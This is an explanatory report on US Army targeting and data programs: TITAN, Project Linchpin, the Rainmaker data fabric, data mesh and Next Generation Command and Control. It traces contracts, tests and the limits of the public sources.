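Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Raytheon, a weapons manufacturer now named RTX, competed to build the station. Each received $8.5 million in 2021 for early design work. More than 140 intelligence analysts and maintainers tried out the designs, according to the U.S. Army's *TITAN update*. In 2022 each company received another $36 million to build a prototype. Palantir won in March 2024. *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024) puts the award at $178.4 million for ten prototypes, five "advanced" and five "basic". Only the advanced version can receive data directly from satellites.

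The Army also wanted a way to supply AI models to TITAN and keep them up to date. DefenseScoop's *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI* (2023) describes Project Linchpin as the Army's first program of record for this purpose, with TITAN as its first customer. According to Graham, Linchpin was to train models to detect objects and alert analysts to possible targets, then retrain them with data from the field. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025) explains that the program also set out to record where data came from and which components software contained, which would address part of Miller's concern. In October 2025 the official responsible for the program said it would probably get a new name, and *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that it would move under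 the Army's next-generation network.

Linchpin would have been a logical program to take on Prometheus's models, because one of its partners was the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, the successor to the AI task force that had helped to develop them. But Palantir supplies TITAN's software and may have replaced the earlier work entirely. There is no public statement on where TITAN's recognition models came from, so TITAN's results are not evidence about Prometheus.

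*1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN* (Glidewell, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the task force became the first unit to receive an advanced TITAN prototype. This was probably the competition prototype that the Army had planned to give to a unit. *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army* (Defense News, 2025) reports that Palantir delivered the first two systems under the larger contract in March 2025, and that officials estimated the Army might eventually buy 100 to 150.

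Production began on a much smaller scale in September 2026, when the Army ordered eight systems, four of each version, for delivery over 18 months. Palantir received $127 million and Anduril, a defense company that makes the hardware, received $65 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. By then, Palantir had delivered all ten prototypes. GovCon Wire's *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* reports that the Army is keeping nine in use, but doesn't explain the difference.

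The Army had tested TITAN at Project Convergence that summer. Officials told DefenseScoop that in those tests it combined images with intercepted signals to locate targets more accurately, much as Nelson had wanted Prometheus to do. Maj. Dell Barnes, a product manager, said that the software recommends likely targets and that an analyst approves or rejects them before they go to the artillery. But Barnes also described the analyst as "on the loop", which means supervising instead of approving, so his two descriptions do not quite match.

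The project manager, Col. Jonathan Lipscomb, said tactics and procedures still needed work, and that the culture among soldiers would have to change before they accepted the technology's results. The officials did not say how many of TITAN's recommended targets were real.

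## How Rainmaker moved data between incompatible systems

Prometheus could find a target and FIRESTORM could recommend a weapon, but other systems could use those results only if they received them in a form they could read. Breaking Defense reported in late 2020 that Army software for artillery, intelligence, logistics and aviation stored data in different forms, so soldiers often had to transfer it by hand. Heininger (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, quotes Brig. Gen. Jeth Rey, who directed Futures Command's network team, calling this the "swivel chair" approach, because a soldier reads from one screen and turns to type into another.

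The Army had adopted standard message formats so that each system only had to translate its data to and from the standard. Building a custom link between every pair of systems would take a lot of work, since 25 systems form 300 pairs. AFCEA's *Data Fabric May Tie Cloud Computing to Army's Future* names two of these formats, the Variable Message Format and the U.S. Message Text Format. Alan Hansen, who led work on intelligence systems at the C5ISR Center, the Army laboratory that developed Rainmaker, told AFCEA that the systems dropped any message that did not conform.

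The formats also left out details that could matter. Upesh Patel, an engineer at the center, told Breaking Defense that it was easy to report "a tank" in a targeting message, but not that the tank had extra armor or active protection. Active protection is designed to detect an incoming missile and destroy it before impact, so it affects which weapon to use. Hansen told Osborn (2022) that the information in a standard message sometimes wasn't good enough to fire on.

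Discarding data also made machine learning harder. A radar might report only an object's location and discard the detailed measurements, which a commander does not need. Hansen pointed out that a program learning to track radars would need those measurements.

### One target report and two readers

Rainmaker was the center's attempt to move full records instead of short messages. Hansen described this data fabric as sitting between the Army's information systems and its networks. Its application programming interfaces (APIs) would give programs defined ways to request data from each other or send it. Each system would connect to Rainmaker, and its data could then go to other systems without anyone retyping it. The Army expected to keep many of its older systems for another decade, so Rainmaker also had to connect those to newer ones.

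This example is invented because the Army does not appear to have published Rainmaker's data format. An intelligence system combines a drone's photograph of a tank with an intercepted radar signal, which reveals that the tank has active protection. The artillery officer who receives the report is allowed to see all of it, but an allied officer is not allowed to see how the Army learned about the protection.

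| Item | Content | Older message | Artillery officer | Allied officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Tank | Included | Visible | Visible |
| Position | Grid reference | Included | Visible | Visible |
| Time seen | 14:05 | Included | Visible | Visible |
| Active protection | Present | Left out | Visible | Visible |
| Source of that finding | Intercepted radar signal | Left out | Visible | Hidden |

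First, the intelligence system's API converts the record to the shared standard, and each item gets a label stating who may see it. Rainmaker then stores the record in encrypted form. Hansen thought encrypting the data itself might let the Army send it over insecure channels. Next, Rainmaker copies the record to a command post near the front, where the artillery software can read the position directly from it.

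When the two officers open the report, the software compares their clearances with the labels. The artillery officer sees all five items and the allied officer sees four. Existing systems often denied a user the entire file because of one restricted item. Hansen called the alternative "cell-based security", in which each item is a separate cell.

Cell-based security depends on how each item is labeled. If the Army also restricted the fact that the tank had active protection, the allied officer would see an ordinary tank and might choose a missile that the protection could stop. If the Army left that fact visible, a leak could reveal to the enemy that the Army could intercept that radar signal. A person or program also has to label every item, and in the U.S. Army's *Army network builds on Europe lessons, looks to industry for data-centric future* (2022), Rey still described tagging data "at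 the attribute level", meaning item by item, as a challenge for industry. Cell-based security was therefore probably more of a goal than a finished feature.

### Sending full records over weak links

The older messages were short because military radio links can be very slow. At 2,400 bits per second, a 100-byte message takes a third of a second to send, a 2,000-byte record takes about 7 seconds, and a 1-megabyte photograph takes about 56 minutes. A system that sends everything to everyone would soon clog such a link.

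Rosenberg's *JADC2 and the art of filling gaps*, an article sponsored by the defense company L3Harris, quotes the Army's description of Rainmaker as synchronizing data over disconnected, intermittent and delayed communications. Synchronizing normally means each site keeps its own copy of the data and exchanges updates when connected. If the tank in the example moved, Rainmaker could send just the new position and time, perhaps 50 bytes. The Army has not explained how Rainmaker decided what to send first.

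Hansen's team looked to banking for ready-made tools, because a payment must also go through correctly if the connection drops halfway. According to AFCEA, the Army used Hewlett Packard's MapR and Cloudera's Hortonworks.

### From a shipping container to a data fabric

Rainmaker was originally the name of a cloud computing center inside a shipping container, which the Army could send to a war zone. The Army built it in 2010 with a contractor named Engility, later part of Science Applications International Corporation. It had more than 1,800 processing cores and a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of storage, according to Engility's website. Hansen said it was built to store and process large amounts of intelligence data, not to connect different systems.

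The Pentagon's intelligence office, which was developing a common data fabric for intelligence, paid for the initial work. The C5ISR Center worked on the part for frontline units, which have limited bandwidth and erratic connections. In an experiment called Enterprise Challenge, the center used a data fabric to connect the Army's main intelligence system to a system that commanders used to direct operations. The Army's network team then approved a three-year Rainmaker project. The project began in October, according to an undated AFCEA article. The year was most likely 2019, since the Army was already testing the result in the fall of 2020.

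Hansen told AFCEA that the goal was to write specifications and standards that the Army's buyers could use to purchase a complete system. Rainmaker could therefore succeed even if no unit received software with that name, which also makes its influence hard to trace.

Three more companies joined in 2020 and 2021. Two of them, Palantir and General Dynamics Mission Systems, each won a contract worth about $2 million after a pitch day to develop a prototype data fabric. Maj. Gen. Peter Gallagher, Rey's predecessor, said the Army was comparing Rainmaker with the vendors' solutions, so the two companies were building possible alternatives or additions to Rainmaker.

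Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, built Rainmaker. On April 20, 2021, Booz Allen (2021) announced in a press release that the C5ISR Center had selected it as primary developer and prime contractor. The firm was to provide a shared data store, analysis tools, and APIs that could take in data in both stored batches and continuous streams. The release does not include the contract's value.

### The side trial of 2020

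According to Breaking Defense, a Rainmaker proof of concept passed detailed targeting data from a simulated brigade command post at Fort Lewis, part of Joint Base Lewis-McChord, to a battalion command post at Yuma. Targets went from Prometheus to FIRESTORM along the same route in the 2020 live fire, but other systems carried them. Gallagher emphasized that the Army did not use Rainmaker's data to target live weapons.

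The Army's claim of 20 seconds from sensor to shooter is therefore not evidence about Rainmaker. If anything, the live fire showed that the Army could connect a few selected systems without it. But Gallagher argued that a network linking every sensor to every weapon would "never happen" without a data fabric.

Munoz (2021), in *US Army works to mesh Rainmaker data fabric into ITN systems*, reports that Army leaders evaluated how Rainmaker moved data between satellites in low and medium Earth orbit that year. This may have been a separate test, or Munoz may be describing the satellite links used in the same trial. Neither account covers how quickly the data arrived or how much of it was lost.

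### Several data fabrics in 2021

Gallagher had promised that Rainmaker would be "fully incorporated" into the 2021 event. That summer, the C5ISR Center worked with Futures Command's long-range weapons team to get targeting data to weapons faster, Munoz reports. Engineers were also connecting Rainmaker to applications in the Integrated Tactical Network, the Army's mix of military and commercial communications equipment for frontline units.

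At the event, the Army tried several data fabrics. Heininger lists one from the Army's science and technology community and others from industry and Army Cyber Command. The science and technology fabric was almost certainly Rainmaker, the only Army laboratory data fabric project that officials named.

After the event, Rey said the Army could not have achieved its sensor-to-shooter results without a data fabric, according to C4ISRNET's *Five things the Army learned about its network at Project Convergence 21* (2021). He did not say which data fabric he meant, so it is unclear how much of the data behind those results Rainmaker carried.

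Rey also said that the division's sensors and autonomous systems had strained the network more than expected. The division also could not see everything that its brigades and smaller units were doing. A data fabric could help it see more by sharing more data, but that would strain the network further unless the Army added capacity or sent less.

### The reported link with FIRESTORM

In September 2022 Lt. Gen. Thomas Todd, the chief innovation officer at Futures Command, told The National Interest (*Rainmaker*, 2022) that Rainmaker and FIRESTORM were two parts of one design, in which Rainmaker integrated the sensors and FIRESTORM linked the shooters. He also called Rainmaker a "reference architecture", a template that other systems follow.

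Todd described a plan and gave no example of the two programs working together. If Rainmaker served as a template, it could apply to FIRESTORM without any Rainmaker software running beside it.

The month after the interview, Todd announced that two unnamed AI algorithms would move into programs of record. He may have meant FIRESTORM and Rainmaker, since in the interview he had named FIRESTORM as an "acceleration effort" and called Rainmaker an AI program. The interview makes FIRESTORM a somewhat stronger candidate. Rainmaker is a less natural fit because its main job was to move data, not to identify or engage targets.

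### What went into the command post software

Rainmaker's later history is best documented for the Command Post Computing Environment, software that combines the separate programs in a command post and gives commanders a shared map. The Army planned to add a data fabric to this software through its Capability Sets, packages of network equipment that it upgraded every two years.

Sources disagree about when Rainmaker first entered these packages. Gallagher said in 2020 that Rainmaker would not be ready for the 2021 set and that the Army aimed to include version 1.0 in the 2023 set. But FIE UNDEF's *EUA*, an Argentine military engineering school's repost of a December 2021 trade article, reports that the 2021 set already included "Rainmaker 0.5". Potomac Officers Club's *Military Leaders Set Sights on Army Data Fabric* repeats this but credits Defense News, so it is probably not independent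 confirmation.

The label "0.5" may have meant the data management already in the command post software, which the article mentions in the same sentence. Munoz, in *US Army working on cloud, data mesh capabilities for CPCE*, reports that the Army was evaluating Rainmaker for that software, but the article is undated and may describe an earlier stage. The plan was to reach version 1.0, with basic analysis tools, in the 2023 set and version 2.0, with machine learning, in the 2025 set.

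The 2021 evacuation of Kabul added to the demand, because the 82nd Airborne Division had trouble getting data out of its many separate systems. The division's chief technology officer said that other military units had struggled to see what was on board incoming aircraft, information they needed to decide which should land first.

In 2022 the Army decided that its first data fabric for units would combine elements of Rainmaker, Army Cyber Command's data platform and industry products. Paul, Hawk and Staeheli, three Army colonels working on the project, describe this plan in *Driving Convergence for Mission Command*. Eimers (2022), in *Army’s mission command convergence efforts laying foundation for tactical data fabric*, confirms that "components" of Rainmaker would go into Increment 2, the next major version of the command post software. The Army approved that version for full development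 in June 2022 and planned to give it to a first unit in 2024.

These two accounts document a line of descent, at least on paper. Neither identifies which components the Army chose, and no public source confirms that units received them.

### Data mesh and Next Generation Command and Control

By October 2022 Army officials were also promoting the "data mesh", in which each part of an organization prepares its own data as a finished product for others to use. Logistics staff, for example, would publish supply data that a commander's map could display, and would remain responsible for keeping it correct. In *Demystifying data across the force* (Bailey, 2022), officials compare the data fabric to a catcher's mitt that collects sensor data, and say the mesh makes sense of that data.

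The mesh was meant to sit on top of data fabrics rather than replace them, and the Army still intended to deliver the fabric for the command post software. It also planned to include a common data architecture in its requests for bids so that different companies' products would work together. This resembles Hansen's goal of giving buyers a set of standards, but Bailey's article does not mention Rainmaker. The similarity could just as well come from the wider software industry, where both ideas were already common.

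The Army's current effort is Next Generation Command and Control. Its four layers are transport (including radios and satellite links), infrastructure (such as servers), data, and applications. Soldiers tried an early version at Project Convergence in March 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence* (2025). Two teams of companies, one led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin, then developed parallel versions with two divisions.

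In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. According to the U.S. Army announcement, the layer combines Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry into a data mesh and uses software from the company Raft to catalog and convert data. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) calls the data layer the heart of the system.

The data layer does much of what the C5ISR Center wanted from Rainmaker, but neither announcement mentions Rainmaker as a source. There is some continuity in people and companies. Rey, by then a lieutenant general, was the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, and Palantir had built one of the prototype data fabrics after the 2020 contracts. However, Palantir's prototype was separate from Rainmaker, and Rey's role is not evidence of where the code came from. Rainmaker was supposed to keep older systems useful by connecting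 them, whereas the Army wants the new system to replace many of them.

In July 2026, soldiers tested the system at Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert, along with about 90 technologies. Officials declared it "ready to scale", but Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division used it, called it "functional but not optimized", according to Terrill (2026) in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that real-time location tracking was useful, but that some applications did not show all the data they needed and equipment lost its connection fairly often. Some hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

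A common data layer also helps only equipment that connects to it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the soldiers at the exercise had a new collection of drones that were not yet part of the system. So six years after the first Project Convergence, the Army was still adding sensors faster than it could connect them.

The October 2026 contract in Lawrence's title provides an initial $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, a headquarters for Army forces in the Pacific. That amount is about 40 times the combined value of the two 2020 prototype contracts. Another headquarters, III Armored Corps, began receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers in September, according to Lawrence (2026), *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. The commander responsible for fielding the system said the schedule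 would depend on available resources, according to Ceder (2026), *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*.

### If the enemy blocks the network

All these systems need a working connection. In September 2021 the Congressional Research Service asked what the Army would do if an enemy went beyond contesting the radio spectrum and denied it, for instance by destroying American satellites. It also asked whether future experiments would test backup ways to find and hit targets beyond visual range.

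Rainmaker's synchronization could help during short interruptions because a command post would still have its last copy of the data. Some of that data would soon be out of date. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometers per hour can be 10 kilometers away after 20 minutes, so its old position may be useless for artillery. Maps, supply records and details of enemy equipment stay useful longer. According to FIE UNDEF's repost, Brig. Gen. Charles Masaracchia, who led the Army's center for command methods, compared the data that troops would need to the three days of food, water and ammunition that infantry carry.

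More routes for the data would make a complete cutoff less likely. In 2021 the Army combined military and commercial satellites and used aircraft that stayed overhead for 20 hours or more to extend the network. But Rey said in a December presentation that the satellite links should be called "resilient" instead of "protected", because he did not want senior leaders to think that nobody could jam them, C4ISRNET reported.

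Extra transmitters can also give away a unit's position. The Congressional Research Service warned that an enemy could detect the Army's signals and strike their source, as the Army was trying to do to the enemy in Project Convergence. Lawrence writes in a report on III Armored Corps that even small signals have led to attacks within minutes in Ukraine. The Army's new equipment is partly a response to this threat, because it allows for smaller command posts that can pack up and move sooner.

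In a May 2026 exercise in Colorado, the Army tested its network against cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats, according to its June announcement. The announcement does not report how long units lost their connections or how well they fought without them. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the system at the July event in the Mojave. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.
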